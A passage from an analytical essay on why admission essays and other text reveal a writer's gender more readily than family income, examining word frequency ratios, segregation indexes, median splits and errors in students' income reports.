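ρ(*j*) = *q*A(*j*) / [*q*A(*j*) + *q*B(*j*)]

The sums run over all phrases *j*, and *q*A(*j*) is the share of party A's phrases that are phrase *j*. The value ρ(*j*) comes from Bayes' rule with even prior odds, so it depends only on the frequency ratio. Multiplying by *q* gives common phrases more influence than rare ones. The result is 0.5 if the parties speak identically and 1 if they share no phrases. For the invented essay words, where the only two outcomes are that the word appears or doesn't, the measure is again higher for the income word (51.2%) than for the gender word (50.5%).

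The phrases that matter most to this measure often have low ratios. Gentzkow and colleagues ranked each phrase by how much the listener's expected certainty would change without it. In the Congress of 2015–16, "American people" topped the Republican list. Republicans used it an estimated 327 times per 100,000 phrases and Democrats 205 times, a ratio of 1.6. "Radical Islam", at 22 to 0, came tenth, but sorting by ratio would have put it far ahead of "American people".

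The measure is hard to estimate because of finite-sample bias. When there are many possible phrases and limited text, many phrases seem to belong to one party just by chance. Bertrand and Kamenica describe the same problem in a 1965 survey of how people spent their time. Some of the poorer respondents gardened for 11 minutes and none for 12, while some of the richer ones gardened for 12 and none for 11. With a formula that uses only the observed frequencies, the twelfth minute of gardening would count as a sign of wealth, even though it plainly isn't one.

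Gentzkow and colleagues checked for this by assigning parties to speakers at random. Random assignment makes the true value 0.5, but the simple estimate stayed well above it. A substantial bias remained even when they dropped 99% of the phrases. The same check would be easy to run on admission essays by shuffling the gender labels among the applicants, recalculating the ratios, and seeing how high the top ones are.

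They used two corrections. The first, the leave-out method, scores each speaker's phrases using ratios calculated from everyone else's speech, so a speaker's favourite expression can't count as evidence about that speaker. It also gives every speaker within a party equal weight, however much they talked. The second, which they preferred, adds a penalty that pulls a phrase's party difference towards zero unless the data strongly support it. It also adjusts for characteristics such as region, so that a southern expression isn't mistaken for a party difference.

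Without the corrections, speech seemed no more partisan in recent years than in the past. With the preferred method, the expected certainty after a one-minute speech, about 33 phrases, was 54% in 1873–75 and 57% in 1989–90, but reached 73% in 2007–09. One phrase reveals much less than 33, just as, in Bertrand and Kamenica's surveys, one television programme reveals less than everything a person watches.

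A later re-examination supports the recent part of this history. *Revisiting Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Hofmarcher, Vavra and colleagues, 2025) analysed Senate speeches from 1981 to 2017 with a model that places speakers on a scale by their choice of words, without using their party, and found the same rise in partisanship. An earlier version, *Gaining Insights on U.S. Senate Speeches* (Hofmarcher, Adhikari and Grün, 2022), describes almost no difference between the parties before the 1990s, then a rapid rise to a peak around 2010. This agreement is useful because the method is so different. But the method measures the distance between the parties' average positions on that scale, so it can't confirm the 73% figure. The analysis also doesn't cover the century before 1981, for which the corrected and uncorrected estimates differ greatly.

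## Why does gender have a few very strong words and income many weak ones?

A word has a frequency ratio of 40 only when one group uses it regularly and the other almost never has a reason to. Schools, clubs and language create several such situations for girls and boys, but it is much harder to think of one for families above and below the median income. Alvero and colleagues make roughly this point when they describe gender segregation as explicit and income segregation as implicit. The origins of their forty listed words support only part of that description.

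### Where the gender words come from

Some of the gender words are segregation vocabulary, meaning words for activities, institutions or identities that belong almost entirely to one group. Others name things that either sex can do but one does far more often. The table groups the twenty words by origin and gives their ratios.

| Origin of the word | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions divide the activity by sex | baseball 14.8, scouting 12.0, eagle 11.9 | softball 41.5 |
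| Open to both sexes, but lopsided | skateboarding 14.5, gaming 12.4, chess 9.7, legos 9.3, lego 8.8, hardware 8.1, rubik 7.0 | cheerleading 12.2, ballet 11.9, makeup 9.7, cheerleader 7.5 |
| Describes someone as female | none | latina 39.3, girl 10.6, girls 8.6, female 8.5, daughter 7.9 |

Eleven of the twenty words are in the middle row. No rule keeps girls out of chess or boys out of ballet, so explicit segregation applies to only a minority of the words. But the two highest ratios belong to "softball", a sport divided by gender, and "latina", a word with a feminine ending. Without them, the highest gender ratio would be 14.8, still about twice the highest income ratio.

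American high schools generally offer baseball to boys and softball to girls. The *2017-18 HS Participation Survey* from NFHS, the national federation of state high school associations, counted 487,097 boys in baseball and 367,861 girls in softball soon after the applicants wrote their essays. Those figures don't show how many girls played baseball or boys played softball, but MIAA's *2024-2025 Athletics Participation Survey* does for Massachusetts. It counted 10,939 boys and 51 girls in baseball, and 7,708 girls and 10 boys in softball. Adjusted for enrolment, a girl was about 830 times as likely as a boy to play softball, and a boy was about 200 times as likely as a girl to play baseball.

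The ratios for the words are much lower, at 41.5 and 14.8. Massachusetts in 2024 may differ from the places where the applicants grew up, but the more obvious reason is that people write about sports they don't play. A boy may mention his sister's softball team. A rough model shows how much this matters:

FR = [*z*A *u* + (1 − *z*A) *v*] / [*z*B *u* + (1 − *z*B) *v*]

Here *z* is the share of each group that plays the sport, *u* is how often players use its name, and *v* is how often everyone else does. If only players used the word, *v* would be zero and the ratio would equal *z*A/*z*B, or about 830 for softball in Massachusetts. If everyone else used it 1/800 as often as players, the ratio would fall to about 41, so a few mentions by non-players are enough to remove most of the contrast.

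High school football is split more sharply by gender than use of the word "football" is. NSGA's *High School Sports Participation Increases for 5th Consecutive Year* (2026) reports 4,334 girls among 1,081,241 players. Yet "football" isn't one of the ten strongest words for men, so its ratio in the essays can't have been above 7.0. Girls may write about going to football games, cheering at them or playing in the marching band. Volleyball is less divided. AVCA's *Girls Volleyball Reaches Historic Half-Million Milestone* reports 502,056 girls and 98,395 boys, about five to one, and "volleyball" is not on the women's list either.

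"Eagle" and "scouting" come from the Boy Scouts of America, which did not open the programme leading to the rank of Eagle Scout to girls until 2019, so no girl in the study could have earned the rank. The ratios of about 12 again suggest that women sometimes used the words, perhaps about a brother or, for "scouting", about the Girl Scouts.

The bottom row has no words for men. One plausible reason is that people mention a trait when it seems noteworthy. An applicant who was the only girl on a robotics team has a reason to write "girl", while her teammates have little reason to write "boy". We can't test this guess with the word list, but if it's right, some of these words indicate situations where women are a minority, and not just femininity.

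### When grammar gives the writer away

"Latina" has a high ratio because of Spanish grammar. Spanish nouns and adjectives for people often end in *-a* for a woman and *-o* for a man, and English borrowed both "Latina" and "Latino". A woman who calls herself Latina therefore states her gender along with her background. Men can also use the word, for instance about their mothers, so its ratio is high but not infinite.

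"Latino" is a weaker clue to a writer's gender than "latina" because it is also the general form. A woman can write about "the Latino community," for example. That probably explains why "latina" is near the top of the women's list while "latino" is missing from the men's.

Every applicant in the study identified as Latinx, so many of the women had a reason to use the word "latina". In a sample of all applicants, a smaller share of essays would contain the word, but it might indicate a woman just as strongly.

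In some languages, writers reveal their gender in ordinary sentences about themselves. A French woman writes *je suis contente* ("I am happy") where a man writes *je suis content*, and many past participles change in the same way, so the ending after *je suis* is an obvious feature to use when guessing gender in French. *Gender Inference of Twitter Users in Non-English Contexts* (Ciot, Sonderegger and Ruths, 2013) found that language-specific features could improve guesses in languages other than English.

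Such endings can combine a high ratio with high coverage, which English activity words rarely do. They are imperfect because people quote others, make spelling mistakes and choose adjectives with only one form. Household income has no equivalent. No ending in English, French or Spanish depends on what the writer's parents earn, although some languages mark social rank or politeness.

### What the income words point to

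The twenty income words have more varied origins, and few of them are about income itself.

| What the word suggests | Below-median income | Above-median income |
|---|---|---|
| Costs and pay | rent 5.6, bills 3.7, wage 3.6 | |
| School programmes | ets 5.4, upward 4.6, eld 3.6 | |
| Migration status | undocumented 6.5, deported 6.3 | |
| Family and neighbourhood | gangs 3.4, nephews 3.3 | |
| Clubs and sports | | eagle 7.0, scouting 7.0, scout 6.0, rowing 6.0 |
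| Foreign places or origins | | switzerland 6.9, paulo 6.7, brazilian 5.9, chile 5.9 |
| Ancestry or religion | | jewish 6.8, irish 6.4 |

Only the first row is about money, and even its link to income is loose. Well-off families also pay bills, and some of them rent. The essays probably differ because poorer applicants had more reason to describe these costs as a problem.

"Ets" (Educational Talent Search) and "upward" are the closest words on the list to an income equivalent of "softball", because they name programmes that select people partly by income. "Upward" almost certainly comes from Upward Bound, a federal programme that prepares students for college if they come from low-income families or their parents have no degree. *Essay Content is Strongly Related to Household Income and SAT Scores* (Alvero, Giebel and colleagues, 2021), the working-paper version of their study of 59,723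 applicants, provides some support for this reading. Their software grouped words that tend to occur together and put "upward", "bound" and "mentor" in the same group.

Still, the two words have ratios of only 5.4 and 4.6. A programme's income limit depends on family size and need not match this sample's median of $43,000. Some participants may qualify because of their parents' education. Most eligible students may never join, which would keep the words' coverage low even if their ratios were higher.

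The word "undocumented" shows how the circumstance behind a word limits how well the word separates income groups. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 26% of poorer applicants and 4% of richer ones had a close relative without legal status, and that only those applicants used the word, all equally often. The word would then be 6.5 times as common among poorer applicants (26/4), the same ratio as in the real list. Whatever the percentages, the word, if used this way, can't separate the income groups better than migration status does, so it may be only fair evidence about income even if it is excellent evidence about migration.

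The above-median words have similar problems. Alvero and colleagues interpret the foreign places as signs of international travel. That is plausible for "switzerland", but "brazilian", "chile" and "paulo" could equally come from applicants whose parents were born in Brazil or Chile. In a sample of Latinx applicants, "irish" and "jewish" may often describe one side of a mixed family. If so, these words reflect income differences between groups with different origins, and they could stop being useful for predicting income in a sample with a different mix of families.

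"Eagle" and "scouting" are linked to both gender and income, each with a gender ratio of about 12 and an income ratio of 7.0. Boys had access to Eagle Scout rank, and boys from richer families were presumably more likely to have the time, money and parental help to pursue it. If essays by men and women were equally long, men wrote nearly nine-tenths of the uses of "scouting" in the collection, even though they were a minority of applicants. The word is therefore evidence about the income of a fair number of men but very few women. Separate income ratios for men and women would show this, but the published list combines them.

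### Measuring separation

The dissimilarity index is a common way to measure how separated two groups are. For groups A and B spread across several places, jobs or activities, it is

D = 1/2 × Σ |*a*ᵢ/A − *b*ᵢ/B|

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the numbers of people from each group in place *i*, and A and B are the groups' total sizes. The index is 0 if both groups are spread across places in the same proportions and 1 if they never share a place.

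Suppose 100 girls and 100 boys each join one club. Ballet gets 60 girls and 10 boys, chess gets 10 girls and 50 boys, and choir gets 30 girls and 40 boys. The differences in shares are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. D is half their sum, or 0.5. Half the girls would have to change clubs to match the boys' distribution.

The formula is the same as for the total variation distance, but with clubs in place of essays. So someone who knew only a student's club could guess their gender correctly 75% of the time (1/2 + D/2).

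The index is 0.99 for Massachusetts students who played either baseball or softball, but only 0.05 for those who played basketball or soccer or ran cross-country, since girls and boys chose among those three sports in similar proportions. Girls and boys mostly compete separately in those sports too, but a boys' soccer team and a girls' soccer team both play "soccer". Separation between two groups makes single words strong evidence of who belongs to which only when the groups have different names for what they do.

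Income is harder to measure because it has no natural pair of groups. Someone has to choose a cut-off first, and the answer can depend heavily on that choice. For example, in an invented town with four neighbourhoods of equal size, the poorest quarter of households all live in one neighbourhood, and the rest are spread evenly across the other three.

| Cut-off | Dissimilarity index | Uncertainty removed by knowing the neighbourhood |
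|---|---|---|
| Poorest 25% against the rest | 1.00 | 100% |
| Poorer half against richer half | 0.50 | 31% |
| Poorest 75% against richest 25% | 0.33 | 15% |

All three results describe the same town. A measure of income segregation should therefore average over many cut-offs. The rank-order information theory index does this with the quantity in the last column:

index = ∫ H(*p*) R(*p*) d*p* / ∫ H(*p*) d*p*

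R(*p*) is the proportion by which knowing a household's neighbourhood reduces uncertainty about which side of cut-off *p* the household is on. H(*p*) is that uncertainty before the neighbourhood is known, measured as entropy. It is largest at the median, so cut-offs near the middle count most in the average. For the invented town, the average over only the three cut-offs in the table is about 0.47.

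A median split can make a strong word look weak in the same way. If the richest tenth of applicants use a word 20 times as often as everyone else, the upper half uses it only 4.8 times as often as the lower half, because the richest tenth make up just a fifth of the upper half (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 = 4.8). Some of the weakness of the income words may therefore come from splitting applicants at the median.

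The sociologists Sean Reardon and Kendra Bischoff have used the rank-order index to track income segregation between neighbourhoods in large American metropolitan areas, where typical values lie between 0.1 and 0.2. These values can't be compared directly with the 0.99 for baseball and softball to show that gender is five or ten times as segregated, because the formulas differ. In the invented town, the same arrangement scores 0.50 on one and 0.31 on the other at the median. The comparison also sets the places where people live against sports they choose from a short list, and the result depends on which sports are listed, as the 0.05 for the other three shows. Women and men are hardly segregated between neighbourhoods at all, because so many of them live together. The figures support the narrower claim that some named activities divide the sexes almost completely, while neighbourhoods come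 nowhere near doing this for income.

### Films, iPhones and perfume

A fairer comparison would test income and gender with the same questions and the same score. Bertrand and Kamenica came close, using American surveys of what people watched, read, bought, used and owned. They used equal numbers from each group, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. For income, they compared the top and bottom quarters of households of the same type, which makes income easier to guess than if they had split everyone at the median. The table gives the single answer that best predicted income or gender in the years they list.

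| Type of question | Best clue to income | Best clue to gender |
|---|---|---|
| Film | *Jerry Maguire* (1998), 58.7% | *The First Wives Club* (1998), 55.3% |
| Television | 2002 Winter Olympics (2004), 63.9% | NFL football (1992), 64.2% |
| Magazine | *Newsweek* (1992), 61.8% | *Woman's Day* (1992), 67.8% |
| Brand | iPhone (2016), 69.8% | Cutex nail polish remover (1992), 68.3% |
| Product | New vehicle (2004), 74.0% | Women's perfume (1992), 90.8% |

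The years in the table are survey years. In the film comparison, rich people were more likely to have seen *Jerry Maguire*, and women were more likely to have seen *The First Wives Club*. A built-in dishwasher was the best product for guessing income in 1992, at 72.2%.

Gender has no consistent lead over income until the last row. The best film and the best brand for identifying income were slightly better than those for identifying gender, and the best television programmes were about equal. Products are different because so many are made for one sex. On the dissimilarity index, using women's perfume separated women from men by 0.82, while buying a new vehicle separated rich from poor by 0.48 and seeing *Jerry Maguire* separated them by 0.17.

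Combining answers made guesses about income much more accurate. All the media questions together predicted the income group correctly about 80% of the time, and all the questions about purchases and possessions did so 85% to 89% of the time. No single item was nearly as accurate. The purchases predicted gender almost perfectly. Magazines were the most informative media for gender, and adding films and television improved the guesses only a little.

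These results fit the idea that gender has a few strong clues and income has many weaker ones, but another test complicates it. Bertrand and Kamenica removed every product that alone identified gender more than 75% of the time. This excluded perfume, lipstick and most other obvious items, yet the remaining answers still identified gender almost perfectly. The survey had more than 7,000 questions on consumer behaviour, so many moderately gendered items remained. Gender can evidently have many weaker clues as well as strong ones. The essay study did not include a similar deletion test.

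Lipstick shows how much coverage matters. In 2004, 76% of women in the main survey said they used lipstick or lip gloss. A second dataset recorded only what people bought while taking part, and just 21% of women in it had bought any. Purchases no longer predicted gender perfectly in that dataset. Lipstick was presumably just as feminine in both, but the second dataset missed most of the women who wore it.

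In 2016, a large set of survey answers about politics, trust, religion and other subjects reversed the usual order, identifying income group 76.8% of the time and gender only 69.2%. The income figure again compares only the top and bottom quarters, which are easier to tell apart, so it doesn't prove that attitudes generally reveal more about income. But it suggests that gender's lead depends on the subject. An essay question about hobbies lets applicants mention softball or ballet, while a question about the national budget would not.

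Income clues also go out of date faster than the strongest gender clues. Owning a telephone answering machine was one of the best signs of high income in 1992. By 2016 the best signs included having Bluetooth in a vehicle and holding a valid passport. Women's perfume and lipstick were near the top of the gender list in all three years shown. If something similar happens in essays, an income classifier would need updating more often than a gender classifier.

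Bertrand and Kamenica also warn that a dishwasher reflects a family's budget more than its culture, since a poorer family may want one but lack the money or the space. The same may be true of some income words in the essays, because rowing and trips to Switzerland are expensive. Other clues in the survey have little to do with affordability. Grey Poupon mustard identified the income group 61.5% of the time in 1992, though most families could presumably afford a jar. But an applicant is more likely to write about rowing than about mustard or a dishwasher, so these surveys are better evidence of how people's lives differ than of what they write in their essays.

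### Income in topics and style

Essays by similar applicants can show whether income is spread over many clues. In the 2021 working paper, Alvero and colleagues combined each applicant's four essays and described the text by its mix of 70 topics, which a program had found by grouping words that occur together. They also described it with 89 measures from LIWC, commercial software that counts features such as commas, long words, pronouns and verbs.

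Among applicants held out for testing, the LIWC measures explained 12.9% of the variation in household income, compared with 16% for topics. SAT scores explained less than either, at 11.9%, although critics often describe the SAT as a test of wealth. Even the topics left about 84% of the variation unexplained, with a correlation of about 0.40 between predicted and reported incomes.

The LIWC result is important because it doesn't depend on particular words such as "rent" or "rowing". More commas and longer words went with higher SAT scores, while more verbs and function words went with lower ones, and the pattern for income was similar. But some LIWC categories count words about family or health, so part of the 12.9% may come from subject matter rather than style. The working paper doesn't report how much the topics and LIWC explain together, and adding the two percentages would count any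 shared information twice.

Some measures of style predicted income poorly. Standard readability formulas, which use features such as sentence length and word difficulty, each explained less than 2% of the variation in income, so richer applicants' essays were not simply harder to read.

The essay question also mattered. In essays about a significant challenge, topics explained 10.5% of the variation in income and LIWC explained 9.7%, compared with 5.6% and 6.5% in essays about the applicant's creative side. It makes sense that applicants would reveal more about family income when writing about hardship than about creativity.

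Topics may also suit income better than gender. The program put "baseball" and "softball" in the same general sports topic, which would hide the strongest gender contrast in the earlier study. It also grouped "latina" with "latino" and with word stems from "undocumented" and "deported". Alvero and colleagues didn't use these topics to infer gender, but a classifier given only the topics would have lost some of its best evidence. Grouping related words may help with income, since a family's money worries can appear as "rent" in one essay and "bills" in another.

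*The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025) points in the same direction, but its result is weaker than it first appears. The study surveyed 1,000 people in Britain and the United States and collected 6,482 of their chatbot prompts. Participants placed themselves on a ten-step social ladder, which the researchers divided into lower, middle and upper groups, so the groups reflect how people see their social position rather than what their household earns.

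Prompts averaged 27.0 words in the lower group, 22.3 in the middle and 18.4 in the upper group. Average word concreteness, on a scale from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), was 2.66, 2.63 and 2.57 respectively. The differences between the lower and upper groups were statistically significant, but a 0.09-point difference in concreteness would be too small to place an individual writer in a group. Differences in greetings, jargon and metaphor were not significant.

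The two income groups often asked about the same subjects in different ways. When asking about money, one person in the lower group wanted to know how to reduce a debt, while someone in the upper group asked how long to invest. A reader can notice this difference even if no single word is used by only one group, but a program would need to learn many such phrases to do the same.

Bassignana and colleagues also trained a classifier on word counts and got a macro-F1 score of 39.25, the average of the three groups' F1 scores. Always choosing the largest group would score 25.02, but that is a weak baseline for this measure, because random guesses in proportion to group size would score about 33, whatever the sizes. The classifier did learn something, but a gain of about 6 points over random guessing hardly supports the study's suggestion that prompts from different groups are "easily distinguishable".

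*Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later found more differences in style. On Reddit, 31 of 94 language features differed between lower- and upper-status communities. The lower-status posts had more verbs, pronouns and adverbs, while the upper-status posts had longer words. But the study took its lower-status posts from forums about poverty and saving money, and its upper-status posts from forums about hobbies such as golf and sailing. The differences may therefore reflect subject as well as status, since someone asking for help with a debt has more reason to write "I" than someone comparing boats. To separate style from subject, researchers would need posts on the same subject by people whose incomes they knew.

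Written text may also leave out one of the best clues to class, which is pronunciation. *Evidence for the Reproduction of Social Class in Brief Speech* (Kraus, Torrez and colleagues, 2019) reported that listeners could judge a speaker's social class from short recordings more accurately than chance. Pronunciation gave them information beyond the words themselves, so they would have learned less from a transcript. But an admission essay also lacks the pitch of a voice, which is usually a strong clue to gender. The experiments concern only social class and human listeners, so they can't show whether moving from speech to writing removes more evidence about class or about gender.

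## How much of the gap comes from the way income is measured?

The income guesses may have been worse partly because of the labels they were checked against, which had problems that the gender labels mostly didn't. Splitting incomes into two classes put $44,000 and $200,000 in the same class, and some of the incomes that applicants reported were wrong. Alvero and colleagues call median income a "crude" outcome and suggest that a finer one might show more.

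### A line at $43,000

Incomes were split at the median of $43,000, so a family with $42,900 was in the lower class and a family with $43,200 was in the upper one. A difference of $300 is unlikely to show in an essay, so a classifier can do little better than guess at random for these two families. But a wrong guess about either of them lowers accuracy as much as mistaking a surgeon's family for one living on the minimum wage.

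A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the classifier gives each essay an income score and guesses "above the median" whenever the score is above its own median. Suppose also that score and income are jointly normal, meaning roughly that each follows a bell curve and that income rises with the score in a straight line, with random scatter around it. If *r* is the correlation between them, then

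accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

The formula comes from geometry. If *x* is income rescaled to have median 0 and standard deviation 1, then the score, rescaled in the same way, equals *rx* + √(1 − *r*²)*y*, where *y* is scatter unrelated to income. Plotting each applicant at (*x*, *y*) gives a round cloud of points. One line through its centre separates high incomes from low ones, another separates high scores from low ones, and the angle between the lines is arccos(*r*). The guess is wrong only for points in the two opposite wedges with this angle, which hold a share arccos(*r*)/π of the cloud. Subtracting that share from 1 gives the formula.

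Incomes in dollars don't follow a bell curve, because a few families earn far more than the rest. But a median split uses only the order of the incomes, so it is enough if they follow a bell curve after a rescaling that keeps their order, such as taking logarithms.

If the neural network's 66.7% on income is a plain accuracy, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. With that correlation, the model predicts very different results for different families:

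| Family's place in the income ranking | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|
| 51st percentile | 51% |
| 60th percentile | 56% |
| 75th percentile | 65% |
| 90th percentile | 77% |
| 99th percentile | 91% |

For a family at the 90th percentile, the income guess would be about as reliable as the average gender guess.

Putting the network's 77.5% on gender into the same formula gives a correlation of 0.76, but that number is hard to interpret because the formula assumes a bell-shaped quantity split in the middle, and the admission form recorded gender as one of two boxes. A more suitable model assumes that women's and men's scores follow separate bell curves with the same spread and different centres. Under that model, the gender result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between the score and the two-way label. The equivalent figure for the two-way income label is 0.4.

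In this model, the correlation is 0.6 for gender and 0.4 for income when both are two-way labels. The correlation for income is 0.5 when income is left as an amount of money, so splitting it at the median accounts for about half of the gap.

The 0.5 may be too high. In their 2021 study of University of California applicants, Alvero and colleagues predicted income as an amount. Topics and style measures together explained 17% of its variation, a correlation of about 0.41, even with four essays from each applicant. At that correlation, the model predicts only 63% accuracy on a median split. The two results may still be compatible, because a few very high incomes can strongly affect a correlation but count like any others in a median split. The two studies also differed in their applicants and in how they measured the text.

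### Leaving out the middle

Under the model, if the researchers had compared only the richest and poorest quarters of families, using the same essays and scores, accuracy at a correlation of 0.5 would rise from 66.7% to about 76%, almost the same as for gender. For the middle half of families, it would be only about 57%. At the lower correlation of 0.41, accuracy for the richest and poorest quarters would be about 71%.

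Bertrand and Kamenica compared the top and bottom income quarters in their consumer surveys. They chose quarters as a compromise between making the groups as different as possible and keeping enough people in the sample. This comparison also reduces the effect of misreported incomes, since only a very large mistake would move a family from the bottom quarter to the top one.

The 76% doesn't show that essays reveal income as well as they reveal gender, because the income test left out the middle half of incomes, which are the hardest to classify. The gender classifier was tested on every applicant, including women and men who wrote about the same things in much the same way. A comparable test for gender would leave out the applicants whose interests were least typical of their gender, and that would raise the score too.

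The calculation shows that whether gender or income is easier to infer can depend on how income is measured, which is decided before anyone reads an essay. The published accuracies show that this program tells women from men better than it tells families above the median income from those below it, but they don't on their own establish the much broader claim that language reveals more about gender than about income.

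### Do students know what their parents earn?

The applicants reported their own family's income, which seventeen-year-olds often don't know. The most detailed evidence from the United States comes from a 1980 national survey in which more than 6,500 parents answered many of the same questions as their children. In *Quality of Responses of High School Students to Questionnaire Items*, Fetters, Stowe and Owings found that students' reports of family income correlated with their parents' reports at 0.50 among tenth-graders and 0.59 among seniors. For the father's level of education, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.89.

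Students' errors probably don't explain all of the disagreement about income. The parents answered about six months after the students. Their figure was also the sum of wages and business income for the parent and spouse, while students chose one of seven bands for the whole family. On the other hand, about a fifth of the pairs were unusable, usually because the student answered "don't know" or skipped the question, and those students might well have guessed badly.

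The survey included more than 500 pairs of twins, which allows another check. Twins' reports of family income correlated at 0.69 among tenth-graders and 0.75 among seniors. If twins made their mistakes independently, the correlation between their reports would be the square of the correlation between one report and the truth. For seniors, the correlation with the truth would then be √0.75, or about 0.87. But twins live in the same home and can easily share a wrong impression, so 0.87 is probably too high. The real figure for seniors in 1980 was probably between 0.59 and 0.87.

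University applicants may be more or less accurate about their family background than the average senior. Fetters and colleagues compared students' answers with their parents' across all the questions about family background. The average correlation was 0.67 for students in the top quarter on a cognitive test and 0.56 for those in the bottom quarter. It was 0.57 for Hispanic students and 0.61 for white students. The applicants in the essay study were all Latinx and were applying to a selective university, so the first pattern suggests more accurate answers and the second suggests less accurate ones. Some applicants may also have filled in the form with a parent beside them, which a student answering a questionnaire in class couldn't do.

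In *Do high school students know their parents' income?*, Anderson and Holt (2017) matched the survey answers of 47,770 Illinois students to their later applications for financial aid, which draw on tax returns. Only 24% had chosen the right one of nine income bands, 31% were one band off, and 45% were further off. Students who got it wrong were twice as likely to guess too high as too low. Some mismatches may have other causes, such as a fall in income between the survey and the aid application, or a student who counted a parent living elsewhere. The study doesn't give a correlation, so its results can't go directly into the formula.

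Younger children are worse at reporting household income. *Do agreements between adolescent and parent reports on family socioeconomic status vary* (Pu, Huang and Chou, 2011) compared the answers of 2,593 students in Taiwan, aged 13 on average, with those of a parent. It measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, with partial credit for near misses. Kappa was 0.86 for the father's education but only 0.44 for household income. The parents' answers were an imperfect standard, since 28% of parents gave no income, compared with 9% of their children.

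Mistakes in reported income affect a median split only when they put a family on the wrong side of the median. If all students overstated their family's income by 20%, the median of the reported incomes would also rise by 20%, and every family would stay in its class. So the tendency to guess too high that Anderson and Holt found is harmless if all students share it to the same degree.

### The cost of a wrong label

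Errors in reported income would limit the measured accuracy of even a program that could work out every family's true income from an essay. The formula gives this limit if *r* now stands for the correlation between reported and true income.

The same model can estimate how well the actual essay classifier would have done with correct labels. If the errors in the reports are unrelated to what students write, the classifier's correlation with true income is 0.5 divided by the correlation between reported and true income.

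| Correlation of reported with true income | Best possible accuracy against reported income | Essay classifier's estimated accuracy against true income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 86% | 69% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 71% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.59 | 70% | 82% |

Reporting errors alone would explain the whole gap between income and gender if the correlation between reported and true income were about 0.66. That is within the range from the 1980 survey, but it would mean that a single essay has a correlation of 0.76 with true family income, which seems implausibly high. If the correlation between reported and true income were 0.50, as it was for the tenth-graders, the ceiling on accuracy would be 66.7%. The neural network scored exactly that, so the essays would have to predict true income perfectly. Either the applicants knew their family's income better than the tenth-graders did, or their mistakes about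 it also affected what they wrote.

The second possibility is quite realistic. A student who believes the family is comfortable may report a high income and write little about rent, even if the parents are struggling. The classifier would then detect the student's belief about the family's income as well as the income itself, and the figures in the last column of the table would be too high. A correlation of 0.8 or 0.9 seems a reasonable assumption for university applicants and would add about 2 to 5 percentage points to the income score.

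### Whose income, and in which year?

Even a correct income figure can be a poor measure of how a family lives. In the essay study, a couple with five children and $50,000 would be above the median, while a mother with one child and $40,000 would be below it. A common adjustment, dividing income by the square root of the number of people, gives about $18,900 for the larger family and $28,300 for the smaller one, which reverses their order. If the larger family's daughter writes about sharing a bedroom and worrying about bills, a classifier will probably guess "below the median" and be marked wrong.

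Adjusting for household size causes a different problem. According to Bertrand and Kamenica, the standard adjustments systematically make households with children look poorer. A program can then predict income largely by detecting children, using signs such as watching *SpongeBob SquarePants* or buying children's medicine. Bertrand and Kamenica avoided this by comparing rich and poor households only within the same household type. A study of essays could do the same if the application form asked who lived at home.

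Income labels also aren't adjusted for local prices. A family with $43,000 can live much better in a small inland town than in San Francisco, but would get the same label in either place. With applicants' postcodes, researchers could compare each family with others in the same area.

Current income can also misrepresent the childhood an essay describes. A girl whose father lost his engineering job last spring may still write about sailing camp. Bertrand and Kamenica say that wealth or lifetime income might be closer to what people mean by rich and poor, but their surveys recorded neither. They used education as a substitute for long-term income and found broadly similar trends over time.

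Assigning income from job titles, as in the Twitter data, avoids misreported earnings but measures the average pay for one person's job instead of household income. Asking students for their parents' jobs might not produce better labels either. In the 1980 survey, seniors' answers about their father's occupation correlated at 0.61 with their parents' answers, barely higher than for income. The correlation for the mother's occupation was only 0.45.

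The gender label had only two options, which simplifies gender, but leaving out applicants who chose neither had little effect on the score. It removed 1,349 essays, about 0.5% of the total, so even if the classifier had got every one of them wrong, its accuracy would have fallen by only about 0.4 points. The data still include any applicants who chose one of the two options although neither was quite right for them. Their effect is harder to estimate because nobody can tell how many there were.

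### How much of the gap is left?

The published scores for income and gender are 10.8 points apart. With the median split left in place, better income reports would probably close 2 to 5 of those points. Correlations allow the split and the reporting errors to be taken together:

| Comparison | Income | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Both as two-way labels | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Income as an amount | 0.50 | 0.60 |
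| Income as an amount, corrected for reporting errors | 0.56 to 0.63 | 0.60 |

The last row assumes a correlation of 0.8 to 0.9 between reported and true income. On these figures, measurement could explain nearly the whole gap. But if the calculation starts from the 0.41 found among University of California applicants, the corrected correlation is only 0.46 to 0.51, and gender is still clearly easier to infer. A reasonable guess is that measurement explains about half the gap, though the true share could be much higher or lower.

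The way income is measured probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In the consumer surveys, purchases and possessions predicted gender more accurately than income group, even though adults reported their own household's income and the researchers compared only the top and bottom income quarters.

Researchers could test the model without new essays by plotting the income classifier's accuracy against the distance of applicants' reported incomes from the median. If the model is right, accuracy should climb from about 50% at the median to 77% at the 90th percentile. If accuracy stays low even among the richest and poorest families, the median split is not the main problem and the essays contain less information about income than about gender.

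To separate the effect of reporting errors from that of language, researchers would need to link essays to tax or financial-aid records, as Anderson and Holt did with survey answers. They could then train and test one classifier on the reported incomes and another on the official ones. An easier test is to use the same essays to predict parents' education, divided into two levels with as close to equal numbers of students as possible. Students report their parents' education far more accurately than income, so if wrong labels are lowering the income score, the education score should be noticeably higher. A higher score wouldn't be conclusive, because parents' education may affect a student's writing more directly than parents' income does. But if the score were no higher, reporting errors would be a much less likely explanation.

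## Does the gap appear in other data and with large language models?

Researchers have found the same gap in tweets, Reddit comments and the advertisements people see on Facebook. Its size is hard to determine because some studies use five income bands and others use twelve, and some label only the people whose income a reader can guess. This work also concerns the writer's own earnings, which can differ from household income. For example, a student may earn nothing while living in a rich household.

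### Tweets

Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues predicted the incomes of 5,191 Twitter users with a correlation of 0.633. Under the bell-curve formula used above for the essays, that correlation would give about 72% accuracy on a median split. The gender model they used in the same study had a reported accuracy of 91.9% on Facebook and 88.9% on Twitter. The Twitter figure is about 17 points higher than the one for income, though the two don't come from the same users.

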